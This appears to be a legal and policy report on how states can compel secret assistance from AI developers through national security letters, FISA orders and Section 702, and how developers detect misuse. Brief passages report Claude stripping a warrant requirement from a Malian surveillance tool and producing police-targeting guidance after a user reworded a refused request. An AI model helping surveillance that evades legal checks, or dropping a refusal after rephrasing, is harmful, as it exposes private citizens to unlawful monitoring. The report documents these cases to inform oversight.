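# Legal powers that let states compel secret help from AI developers

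## What secret compelled assistance is, and how misuse is normally noticed

Compelled assistance is help that the law requires a company to give a government, with a penalty for refusing. Police forces and intelligence agencies have relied on it for decades, mainly to get information about the customers of telephone companies, email providers and cloud services. Often the authorities can also issue a nondisclosure order, or gag order, which forbids the company to reveal that it received the demand or to disclose its contents.

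AI developers are a newer target. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of rivals store the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. They also build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which armies and intelligence services want. The American government could compel these developers through national security letters, orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and the Defense Production Act. China has a National Intelligence Law, and Britain and Australia can order a company to build or keep a technical capability. A government could try to use such a power to make unlawful use of a frontier model while a gag order kept the developer quiet. Whether anyone outside would notice depends first on what the government asked for.

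A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Feldman (2026) explains in *The Collection Fallacy* that training turns data into statistical patterns in the weights rather than storing it as records, which is why American intelligence rules written for filing cabinets and databases fit AI badly. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without its developer and can change how it behaves by training it further, which is called retraining. Most customers never hold the weights. They send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, under a usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do with the model.

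### Six kinds of help

A state might demand any of the following from an AI developer. The list runs from the least intrusive to the most.

1. Stored account records: a user's name, email address, payment details and the like.
2. Stored conversations: the user's past prompts and the model's answers.
3. Live monitoring of a user: copies of new conversations, passed to the agency as they happen.
4. Priority supply: the model that other customers get, but ahead of them in the queue.
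5. Supply without the developer's restrictions: the same model, free of the usage policy.
6. A changed model: a version that the developer has retrained to the government's wishes.

Requests for stored data are routine. OpenAI (2026), in its *Government User Data Request Policy*, asks US agencies for a subpoena, court order or warrant before it hands over account records, and for a warrant or its equivalent before it hands over conversations. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that American law requires a warrant for conversations because prompts and answers are the "contents" of communications, as search queries are. She thinks the federal government agrees, since an agent seeking a warrant against OpenAI cited the statute on stored communications, though she allows that he may have copied the citation from a template.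 The number of requests is small but growing. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for account records and 146 for content in the first half of 2026, up from 224 and 75 in its report for the previous half-year.

An agency can also start with a prompt and require the company to identify who typed it. The warrant that Pfefferkorn discusses concerned one account, but a company that can find one account from a prompt can presumably list every account that sent the same words. She compares this with the warrants that made Google identify all the phones near a crime scene. These grew to over a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply.

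That defence fails against live monitoring, where the agency collects each conversation as it happens. Live monitoring also requires the company to set up a feed and keep it running without the user knowing.

Under priority supply, the government demands the model itself rather than information about its users. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates three demands that people often conflate in public debate. Serving the government before other customers changes neither the product nor its terms. Dropping the usage policy changes the terms but not the weights. Retraining changes the weights, and Rozenshtein thinks the result looks much more like a new product, which makes the demand harder to justify under a law about supplying existing ones. The distinction began to matter in practice in February 2026, when the Pentagon insisted on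 "any lawful use" of Anthropic's model, Claude. According to Anthropic's public statement, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards.

Waiving the usage policy may not get a government what it wants, because developers also train models to refuse certain requests. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, quotes Anthropic's document on Claude's intended values, under which Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of such a lab, imagines the military obtaining the newest model on its own terms. The model still declines to sort what look like intercepted private messages, so the military comes back to demand a retrained one. The scenario is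 hypothetical, but the mechanism is real, so a government that first demands unrestricted supply can easily end up demanding a changed model.

The list ranks demands by how much they require of the developer, which doesn't always match how dangerous they are or how easy they are to detect. An agency that already holds the weights could retrain the model itself, so there would be no order to the developer that could leak. Feldman notes that guidance from the US Director of National Intelligence in November 2024 already covers agencies that modify models. But jhallard estimates that a model handed over once falls behind the frontier within about three months. A government that wants to stay current needs the developer's help repeatedly, and each delivery lets people in on the secret.

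Companies sometimes help a government without being compelled. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* that OpenAI limited access to its latest models in 2026 because the US government asked. Anthropic disabled two of its models on June 12 of that year under an export-control directive. The directive was an order, but it was publicly known and required the company to withhold a product. A company may also give in to a threat. Rozenshtein quotes the former military appeals judge James Baker, who observes that the mere availability of a power is sometimes enough leverage. A law can then secure a company's help without an order that could be counted or disclosed.

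### Lawful secrecy and misuse

Government-directed misuse occurs when officials order a use of a model that breaks the law or evades the checks meant to bind them. OpenAI makes nearly the same distinction in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which commit it not to support the use of its technology "to violate the laws that govern public authority" or to get around elections, audits and approval requirements.

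*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a contractor, probably a consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to write most of a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but at the contractor's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that compiles a dossier on any phone number. The contractor got this help through a subscription, and nobody compelled Anthropic to provide it.

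The definition of misuse depends on the law and on public checks, so breaching a developer's usage policy does not automatically count. A military may lawfully do things that a developer forbids its customers to do, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about such uses. Where the law puts few limits on officials, the definition covers little of what they do, however bad their conduct. It also excludes some abuses of surveillance orders. An agency that unlawfully collects someone's conversations has abused its power over the developer, but it has not misused a model unless a model reads them.

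Most secret orders serve ordinary purposes and do not concern AI. An investigator who wants a suspect's email has an obvious reason to keep the request from the suspect. The warrant to OpenAI came out of a child abuse investigation, as Gizmodo reported in *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, and few people would want the target forewarned. Even when the public is not told, such an order is lawful if a statute permits it, the agency stays within its terms, and the courts or inspectors appointed by law can examine it.

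In *Deep Secrecy*, a law article on the structure of government secrets, Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets, where the public knows that it is being denied something, from deep ones, where a small group of officials hides the fact that there is anything to hide. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* contains a shallow secret. It gives the number of national security demands the company received in 2024 as between 0 and 99, so readers learn that such demands are possible but can't tell whether there were any. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct. The public may know that a programme exists and still be unable to tell whether it is lawful.

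### How a developer catches ordinary misuse

When an ordinary customer misuses a model, the developer usually finds out because the traffic passes through systems it can monitor. Some checks come before any conversation. Anthropic may ban accounts opened from places it does not serve, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. A copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) shows that it also began asking some users to prove their identity in 2026.

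After that the work is mostly automatic. Classifiers, programs that scan prompts and answers for signs of abuse, flag suspicious activity. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts, improve the detection tools and, where relevant, tell governments, other companies and the public. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users lodged 398,000 appeals and won about one in ten. Most of these bans have nothing to do with spies. Over a year, Anthropic banned a narrower group of 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber operations, and it credits those bans to a combination of automated safeguards and human investigation.

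Outsiders also help AI developers notice misuse. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) that its inquiry into a Cambodian fraud ring began with a lead from WhatsApp. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan propaganda account. Misuse seldom stays on one platform, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so one company's published report can show another what to search for.

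These checks do catch governments. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes banning accounts that it tied to a Chinese municipal cyber police unit, Iranian domestic security bodies and officials of the United Arab Emirates. ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the checks don't work consistently. After Claude refused one Chinese user, the user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control". In another Chinese case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. In Mali, the ban stopped only the consultant's design work, because the finished platform runs on the agency's own machines with a different model. Anthropic eventually found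 these cases, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

In all of these cases the governments were customers, and none could force an American company to stay silent. The developer could look at what they were doing, refuse to continue, and disclose it publicly. A government with legal power over the developer might remove each of those freedoms.

The developer's ability to see how its model is used is the first check on misuse to be lost if the model runs on a classified network, a government computer system cut off from the public internet. In a court filing of April 2026, Anthropic argued that it cannot see or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, said it could verify compliance with its own Pentagon contract by running and updating classifiers itself, according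 to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Both companies had a motive for what they said, since Anthropic was fighting the charge that it might interfere with military operations and OpenAI was defending a deal that critics disliked. The two systems may also differ in design, and outsiders cannot inspect either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied to OpenAI that secret agreements and technical assurances have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

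The developer's second freedom is to refuse service, as it does when it bans a user. Compelled assistance is meant to override such refusals. Disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a developer would comply under protest and immediately go to court. The model itself may keep refusing after the developer complies, but only until someone retrains it.

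Nondisclosure orders can also limit what a developer tells outsiders. OpenAI's policy is to notify users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids it, and to notify them afterward once a nondisclosure order expires. If the order has no end date, users may never be told. A gag order that covered a misused model could also stop the developer from sending a tip to another company or publishing a threat report, the two ways people outside the developer learn of ordinary misuse.

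"OpenAI does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it," the company wrote in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026). It assigned that role to elected officials and public institutions, and offered them $5 million in training, technical support and credits. There is a good argument for this, since nobody elected the developers. But it means that misuse might be noticed only by an inspector with a security clearance, who could even end it without the public ever hearing of it.

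### What secrecy does to the evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether anyone would notice, and secrecy affects them differently.

- Legal texts and rulings: anyone can read the published statutes, but officials and judges may interpret them in documents that stay classified.
- Official counts and inspections: agencies round the numbers into ranges, publish them late and black out the details of what inspectors found.
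- Secret orders that later became public: only those that someone leaked, fought or declassified are available, and they may not resemble the rest.
- Disputes between governments and AI developers: the known ones are those in which both sides were free to talk.
- Experiments on finding hidden changes in models: researchers can work in the open, but on changes that they planted themselves, without knowing what a state would plant.
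- Arguments about safeguards: if a safeguard failed under a secret order, the people who proposed it might never find out.

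## National security letters: what the FBI can demand without a judge

A national security letter (NSL) is a written demand from the FBI for certain customer records. No judge has to approve it, and the FBI can forbid the company to reveal that it received the letter. Congress passed the main NSL statute, section 2709 of title 18 of the US Code, in 1986 as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and amended it heavily in 2006 and 2015. In *In re National Security Letter* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, classed NSLs as a kind of administrative subpoena, a tool that many agencies use to demand records.

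### What a letter can ask for

Only the FBI Director, a headquarters official ranked Deputy Assistant Director or higher, or a field office head designated by the Director may sign an NSL. The signer must name a particular person, entity, telephone number or account, and certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation to protect against international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities. Because relevance is enough, the customer need not be a suspect. An investigation of an American must not rest "solely" on activities that the First Amendment protects, so it may rest partly on what the person said.

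The FBI may then request the customer's name, address, length of service and toll billing records, which for a telephone show the calls made and their cost. It may not request the content of any communication. The statute's opening subsection also obliges companies to hand over "electronic communication transactional records", a phrase that could cover logs of online activity, but the subsection on what the FBI may request omits them. Under the narrow reading, which excludes these records, the FBI could get little more than a chatbot user's name, address and account age. Including them might add the time of every session. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and Anthropic's equivalent report both fit the narrow reading, since they describe NSLs as a way to request "limited information about a user's identity".

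AI developers hold many kinds of data that section 2709 does not list. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion among technology companies, academics and civil society groups about what governments might seek. Besides conversations, a developer may keep what its systems have inferred about a user. If the user has connected an AI agent to an email account or a browser, the agent may also have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials.

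Because an NSL must name a person, entity, telephone number or account, it is also hard for the FBI to use one to start from a prompt and find out who typed it, as investigators did with their warrant to OpenAI. Congress ruled out mass searches of this kind in 2015, when it barred the use of NSLs for bulk collection of communications records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*. But an agent who already has a username can use an NSL to get the user's real name without asking a judge.

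Four other NSL statutes cover bank records, credit reports and similar financial information. They matter to AI developers only indirectly. In principle, the FBI could use one to learn who holds the bank account that pays for a chatbot subscription.

Section 2709 obliges companies to comply but contains no penalty for refusing. *Judicial review of requests for information*, section 3511 of the same title of the U.S. Code, sets out how requests are enforced and challenged. If a company refuses, the FBI needs a judge to enforce the request. The Attorney General can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt. The company can also go to court first and ask a judge to set the request aside as "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful".

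### The gag order

An NSL does not come with a gag automatically. An official of the same rank as those who may sign the letter must certify that disclosure may cause one of four harms:

- danger to national security
- interference with a criminal, counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation
- interference with diplomatic relations
- danger to somebody's life or physical safety

After that, the company and its officers, employees and agents may not tell anyone that the FBI sought or obtained the records, except the people whose help they need to comply, a lawyer, and anyone else the FBI permits. Those people are bound by the same gag. The FBI can ask the company to identify any of them except the lawyer.

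An AI developer may therefore tell the engineer who retrieves the account record about the letter, but it may not tell the user, a reporter, a member of Congress, or a colleague on the safety team who has no part in retrieving the record.

Since 2015, a company that wants to speak about a letter has had two ways to challenge the gag. It can petition a district court, or it can notify the government that it wants a review, and the government then has 30 days to ask a court for a nondisclosure order. The second route is useful to a company that can't afford to sue the FBI or doesn't want to. In both cases the gag stays in force during the process, and the government must give the court specific facts about the harm it fears. The judge may read those facts without showing them to the company, and must close the hearing and seal the papers as far as secrecy requires.

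The judge must grant the order if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the four harms. The courts read "reason" here as "good reason". The standard does not require the judge to weigh the public's interest in knowing. A company that believes the demand itself is unlawful has to challenge it separately.

The FBI also reviews its own gags under procedures that the Attorney General adopted in November 2015. A gag ends when the FBI closes the investigation or three years after the investigation began, unless the FBI decides that one of the four harms is still likely enough to justify the gag. If the FBI keeps the gag after both reviews, it is up to the company to challenge it.

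The phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare, which had both challenged their gags in court, benefited from these reviews. The FBI closed the investigation behind a letter CREDO had received in 2011 and told the company it could now confirm the letter and say whether it had complied, but could not identify the customer. Cloudflare got a similar notice about one of its two letters from 2012, and the FBI also let it name the accounts.

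### The First Amendment argument

The rules used to favour the government much more. Under the 2006 version of the law, the company had to challenge the gag in court, and the judge had to accept a senior official's certification of harm as conclusive unless the official had acted in bad faith. In *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York (the Second Circuit) ruled that deferring to officials in this way was unconstitutional. It also barred the FBI from enforcing a gag unless the government took the matter to court. "John Doe" was Nicholas Merrill, the owner of a small internet company, who spent years under the gag.

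CREDO and Cloudflare, represented by the EFF, then took the argument further in California. In 2013, District Judge Susan Illston held that the gag provisions violated the First Amendment and ordered the FBI to stop issuing the letters, but suspended her order during the appeal. She refused to set aside four later letters because the FBI had issued them with the safeguards the New York court had called for. Congress wrote similar safeguards into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, and the appeals court sent the case back to Illston.

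The second time, Illston upheld the law. She found good reason for three of the gags but not for the two on CREDO's 2013 letters, because she thought the government had not adequately explained the harm disclosure could cause. The government appealed her decision on those two gags, then dropped the appeal.

The companies objected that the gag kept them out of a political debate about the power the FBI had used on them. American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and more so when officials impose the restriction before anyone has spoken. The Supreme Court requires official censorship schemes to include three safeguards, known as the *Freedman* safeguards after a 1965 case about film licensing. Any restraint before a court has ruled must be brief, the court must rule quickly, and the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof. The government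 needed to keep sensitive information confidential, which courts accept as a compelling interest when national security is at stake.

In *In re National Security Letter* (2017), three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with the companies that the gag restricts speech because of its content and must therefore satisfy strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free speech law. They still upheld the law, reasoning that it was narrow enough because a senior official must find a reasonable likelihood of harm, not just a possibility, before imposing each gag, and a court can review every one. They added that strict scrutiny does not require perfect tailoring. They doubted that the government had to provide the *Freedman* safeguards here, but found that it did so anyway through the 30-day deadline, the instruction to courts to rule quickly and the burden of proof on the government.

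When the court reissued the opinion in 2022, Chief Judge Mary Murguia agreed with the result but wrote separately to argue that the gag is a prior restraint, the kind of advance ban on speech that courts distrust most. The majority answered that the Supreme Court does not use that term for every law that bars speech in advance. The classification matters because the Constitution would require the *Freedman* safeguards for a prior restraint, so Congress could not later remove them.

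The court's reasoning is weakest on how long the process can take. The law gives the government 30 days to apply but sets no deadline for judges, who "should rule expeditiously". CREDO waited at least four years before it could confirm its 2011 letter, and the FBI, rather than a court, released it from the gag. One of Cloudflare's gags from 2012 was still fully in force when the court ruled. Misuse could therefore be over before anyone relying on this procedure was free to expose it.

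The ruling also covers only how the law applied to these companies, because they did not argue that it could never be constitutional. The letters in the case asked for subscriber information. A developer under a gag about something more serious could bring its own challenge, but it would start at a disadvantage because the Ninth Circuit repeated its holding in a later case, *In re Three National Security Letters*, in which Microsoft, Google, Apple and Facebook jointly filed a brief.

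### Whether a chatbot company counts

Section 2709 applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider". Phone companies and email services plainly qualify, but Congress did not have chatbots in mind when it passed the law in 1986. It distinguished electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, from remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing.

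Most legal writing on chatbots asks whether investigators need a warrant to read conversations. For that question, it may not matter whether a developer is classed as an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. Pfefferkorn concludes that AI companies are one or the other or both, and the application for the OpenAI warrant cited the rules for both. The distinction matters for an NSL because section 2709 covers only communication services. If a developer only processes what its users send, the FBI cannot use this statute against it.

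There is a fair case that chatbots qualify. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, argue that a prompt is an electronic communication even though no second person receives it. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years. But both arguments are about the messages, and a company can receive messages without being in the business of carrying them, as an online shop does when it takes an order.

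A sceptical judge might see it roughly that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* explains that the stored-data part of the 1986 law does not cover records held by a party to the communication, and the company behind a chatbot is arguably the other party. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's write-up of a 2026 privacy conference session, reports that specialists there thought many chatbots are probably both kinds of service. They conceded that a court could disagree because the definitions are technical and outdated. Pell and Salgado themselves want Congress to redefine "processing services", which suggests that the old categories fit awkwardly.

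Changes in AI products may make it clear whether the NSL statute covers their developers before a court rules on the question. An agent that reads and sends its user's email looks much more like a communication service than a chatbot that only answers questions does. The large developers are therefore likely covered, but this is unsettled, and if a court has decided the question in an NSL case, its ruling might be under seal.

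Privacy advocates want AI companies to count as communication services because that label supports a warrant requirement for conversations, but it also lets the FBI demand a user's name without a warrant. On Pfefferkorn's reading, a developer that was only a remote computing service would keep the warrant requirement and fall outside section 2709. OpenAI and Anthropic do not take that position in their transparency reports, which treat NSLs as demands that the government can send them. The same definitions also shape surveillance under Section 702 of FISA, as Pervaiz (2026) points out in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*.

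### Identifying a user, not changing a model

An NSL can compel an AI developer to hand over only stored account records, the least intrusive kind of help a state might want. The FBI could still do harm with an NSL, for example by identifying a critic who had used a chatbot under a false name. The Justice Department's inspector general has documented FBI misuse of NSLs.

The statute covers records in the company's "custody or possession", so the developer hands over only what it already has. Its text doesn't let the FBI demand a live feed of conversations, a copy of the model or any change to the weights. If an NSL included such a demand, the developer could refuse and leave the government to defend it before a judge.

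The gag might not apply to an order to retrain a model. It forbids disclosing that the FBI sought or obtained "information or records" under section 2709, and with such an order the FBI would be seeking neither. Relying on that reading would be risky, and an employee would need good legal advice first.

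## FISA orders: surveillance with a provider's forced help

An NSL gets the FBI little more than a user's identity. American intelligence agencies usually rely on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to read someone's past conversations or follow new ones as they happen. Congress passed the act in 1978 after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had spied on people in the United States because of their political views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The act created the FISA Court, which sits mostly in secret and usually hears only from the government.

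The government can compel a provider's help under FISA in two ways. Under a traditional order, a judge approves the surveillance of one target. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, the court approves a programme for up to a year and officials choose the targets themselves. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues for now.

### Traditional orders

Section 1805 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of order*, sets the rules for a traditional order. The Attorney General must approve the application. A judge must then find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that a foreign power or its agent is using or is about to use each account or place the agency wants to watch. The judge can't treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects. These requirements are much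 harder to meet than the relevance test for an NSL.

The order must describe the target, the type of communications, the means of surveillance and the period. It lasts up to 90 days if the target is an American, and up to a year if the target is a foreign power or a foreigner acting for one. The government can apply for extensions. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start the surveillance without an order, but must apply to a judge for one within seven days.

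If the government asks for a company's help, the judge directs the company to provide "all information, facilities, or technical assistance necessary to accomplish the electronic surveillance". The company must protect the secrecy of the surveillance and cause only "a minimum of interference" with the target's service. The government pays for the help at the going rate.

This duty covers common carriers, landlords, custodians and any "other specified person", so a chatbot company could not avoid it by claiming not to be a communication service.

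### Section 702

Section 702 grew out of a programme that the Bush administration ran outside FISA after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it considered the act too burdensome. The programme collected communications between people abroad and people in the United States without going to the FISA Court, and became public in 2005. The court approved a version of it in January 2007, but in May it insisted on approving each target itself. The administration complained that this took too many resources and left gaps in its intelligence. Congress responded by passing a temporary law in August 2007 and Section 702 in July 2008.

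The procedure appears in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*:

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification, under oath and under seal. It includes their procedures for choosing targets, for limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and for searching what they collect.
2. The court checks those procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It can approve the programme for up to a year.
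3. The agencies pick targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad. No judge reviews each choice.
4. The Attorney General and the Director send providers written orders to help, called directives.

A directive can require "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection. This wording is nearly the same as the traditional order's but omits the word "technical", so if anything it is broader. The directive carries the same duties of secrecy and minimum interference. The certification does not have to identify the facilities where the collection will happen, so the court could approve a year of surveillance without learning from the certification that an AI developer would be one of the providers.

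Section 702 prohibits officials from deliberately targeting anyone in the United States or an American anywhere. They also can't target a foreigner as a pretext for watching a particular person in the United States. In 2024, Congress banned "abouts" collection, which means gathering messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from that target. This ban should prevent the government from directing an AI developer to scan every user's prompts for a suspect's email address. Requiring a live feed from the suspect's own account would be an ordinary use of the law if the suspect is a foreigner abroad.

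The collection still includes messages between Americans and targets. To search it for an American's messages, an FBI agent needs approval from a supervisor or an FBI attorney, but not from a judge. If the search term identifies an American politician or news organization, the FBI's Deputy Director normally has to approve the search. Collecting chatbot conversations may bring in fewer Americans' messages than collecting email, since the other party is usually a machine. That difference disappears when the target connects an AI agent to an inbox containing other people's messages.

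### Secrecy, immunity and the right to object

A FISA order requires the company to help in secret, so it doesn't need a separate gag as an NSL does. A company that warned its user would violate the order. The company must store any records it keeps of what it did under security procedures that the government has approved. Section 1805 sets no end date for the secrecy and has no equivalent of the FBI's review of old NSL gags.

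In return, the company gets legal immunity. Customers can otherwise sue a provider that improperly discloses their communications, but a user who learned of the surveillance could not successfully sue the developer for help it gave in accordance with the order. The immunity covers only help that the order requires, so a developer has a good financial reason to refuse informal requests and to ask for everything in writing. It has much less reason to contest a formal order that looks doubtful, because it is immune if it complies.

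A provider that objects to a Section 702 directive can challenge it in the FISA Court. If the provider refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold it in contempt if it still disobeys. The target doesn't know about the directive and so can't contest it. The court may never hear the provider's objections unless the provider is willing to pay for a case on behalf of a customer who may never learn of it.

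### Who counts as a provider

A directive can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for this part of FISA define that term far more broadly than the NSL statute defines its similar-sounding term. The examples in the right-hand column are the most likely fits in the AI industry, but no published ruling confirms them.

| Category in the statute | Likely example in AI |
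|---|---|
| Telecommunications carriers | The network company that carries a developer's traffic |
| Services that let users send or receive messages | An AI agent that handles email |
| Services that offer the public computer storage or processing | A chatbot company or a cloud host |
| Other communication services with access to messages | A messaging app with a built-in assistant |
| Other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, or may do so (added in 2024) | A data centre that rents out space for servers |
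| Officers, employees, custodians and agents of any of these ("custodian" added in 2024) | An engineer at any of these companies |

Congress added the equipment category because the government had lost a case. In 2022 the FISA Court ruled that a company that had received a directive did not meet the older definition, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023. The appeal judges suggested that it was up to Congress to change the definition if it was out of date. The company's name and business are redacted in the published opinions, but The New York Times reported that it ran a data centre for cloud computing.

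The last category in the older text was other "communication service" providers that had access to messages. The new category drops the word "communication" and requires only access to equipment that "may be used" to carry or store messages. Read literally, this covers almost any business with a Wi-Fi router. Congress exempted places that serve primarily as hotels and other lodging, homes, community facilities or restaurants, but not offices, shops or gyms. The exemptions suggest that lawmakers saw how broadly the text could be read.

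Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that few expansions of surveillance power in American history had been so dramatic or frightening. He warned that the government could force a cleaner or a night guard to plug a device into an office server. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, objected that a landlord, unlike an email company, can't pick out one customer's messages. The landlord might therefore have to give the National Security Agency access to the equipment itself and trust the agency to take only what the law allows.

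The Justice Department responded in an April 2024 letter to the Senate, promising to use the new definition only for the type of provider in the court case. Congress did not put that limit in the statute, so a later administration could abandon it. Because the type of provider is still officially secret, the public can't check whether the department is keeping its promise. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Intelligence Committee, supported narrower wording afterwards, but it did not become law.

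The large AI developers probably met the definition before 2024. Section 702 covers both communication and processing services, so it doesn't matter here which of the two a chatbot is. It also covers cloud hosts, which rent computing power to developers and the public, as processing services. In AI, the 2024 change mainly affects data centres and other companies with access to the machines.

If officials sent a directive to the cloud host or the data centre, the developer might not know about the surveillance. Encryption would protect prompts on their way to the server, but the model generally has to work on readable text, and whoever controls the machine may be able to copy that text. Some newer chips are designed to prevent this. The statute also counts an individual employee as a provider. On a literal reading, officials could serve a directive on one engineer and keep it secret from the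 rest of the company, including the lawyers who would normally challenge it. No public evidence shows that officials have done this to an AI company.

### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired after Congress failed to agree on the terms of a renewal, but this did not stop the surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), orders, authorizations and directives already in force remain so until they expire. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that in March 2026 the FISA Court approved another year of surveillance. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as March 17, 2027.

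Some commentators thought that providers might now refuse to help, either because the law behind the directives was no longer in force or because their immunity might have ended too. The Congressional Research Service reports these doubts but points to rules that largely resolve them: the immunity expressly continues for existing directives, and the FISA Court can still enforce them. The court faced a similar question in 2008, when the temporary law of 2007 had expired and a provider, later revealed to be Yahoo, was resisting a directive. The court ruled that the directive was still binding and that the court still had the power to enforce it. The Court of Review upheld the result without discussing that power.

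A company that received its first directive after June 12 would have a better argument. The transition rule preserves directives that officials had already issued, and a new one does not obviously qualify. The government could reply that the rule also preserves the authorization approved in March, and that sending directives is part of carrying it out. This could matter for AI developers, some of which may not have received a directive before the lapse.

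The surveillance relies on the court's March opinion, which is still unpublished even though Congress wrote a rule to make such rulings public. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the judge found serious problems with tools that agencies use to filter searches, and that the deadline for releasing the opinion passed on September 13. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law by withholding the opinion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for it on November 24.

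If Congress does nothing before the March authorization expires, the government will generally need a traditional order for each target. In June, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. FISA's immunity covers help under court orders, emergency requests and directives, so a company that helped under an executive order alone could be taking a legal risk.

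Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it before the new Congress arrives in January. Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, as Baratta reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act early because he expects the next Congress to pass a very different law. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, objects to attaching it to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the defense bill would include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

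Most of this argument is about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages after an agency has collected them. A warrant rule would protect Americans, but it would not change what a developer has to do when it receives a directive. That depends on how the law defines a provider. One of the pending Senate bills, S. 3893, would narrow that definition and require warrants, while a House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 as it stood.

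### Could an order make an AI assistant report on its user?

Suppose the FISA Court finds probable cause that a scientist in Boston is working for a foreign intelligence service. Her AI assistant answers questions, reads her email and listens for spoken requests on her phone. The government needs a traditional FISA order to target her because she is in the United States.

The agency could most easily justify demanding a copy of every conversation she has with the assistant. The developer already has the text on its servers and could send it to the agency without changing how the assistant works. The copying would happen outside the model, so nobody could discover it by testing or questioning the model. A demand for her email would be harder to justify. The order has to specify the communications it covers, so the agency might have to list her mailbox separately. For stored files, it might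 need a different kind of FISA order, one for a physical search.

Next, the agency might ask the developer to turn on the phone's microphone when she has not spoken to the assistant. The closest public precedent is *The Company v. United States* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit considered an in-car system that drivers used to call for help. To recover a stolen car, the company could open a phone line into it and hear the people inside. The FBI obtained court orders that made the company use this feature to eavesdrop on suspects. The company obeyed at first and then objected.

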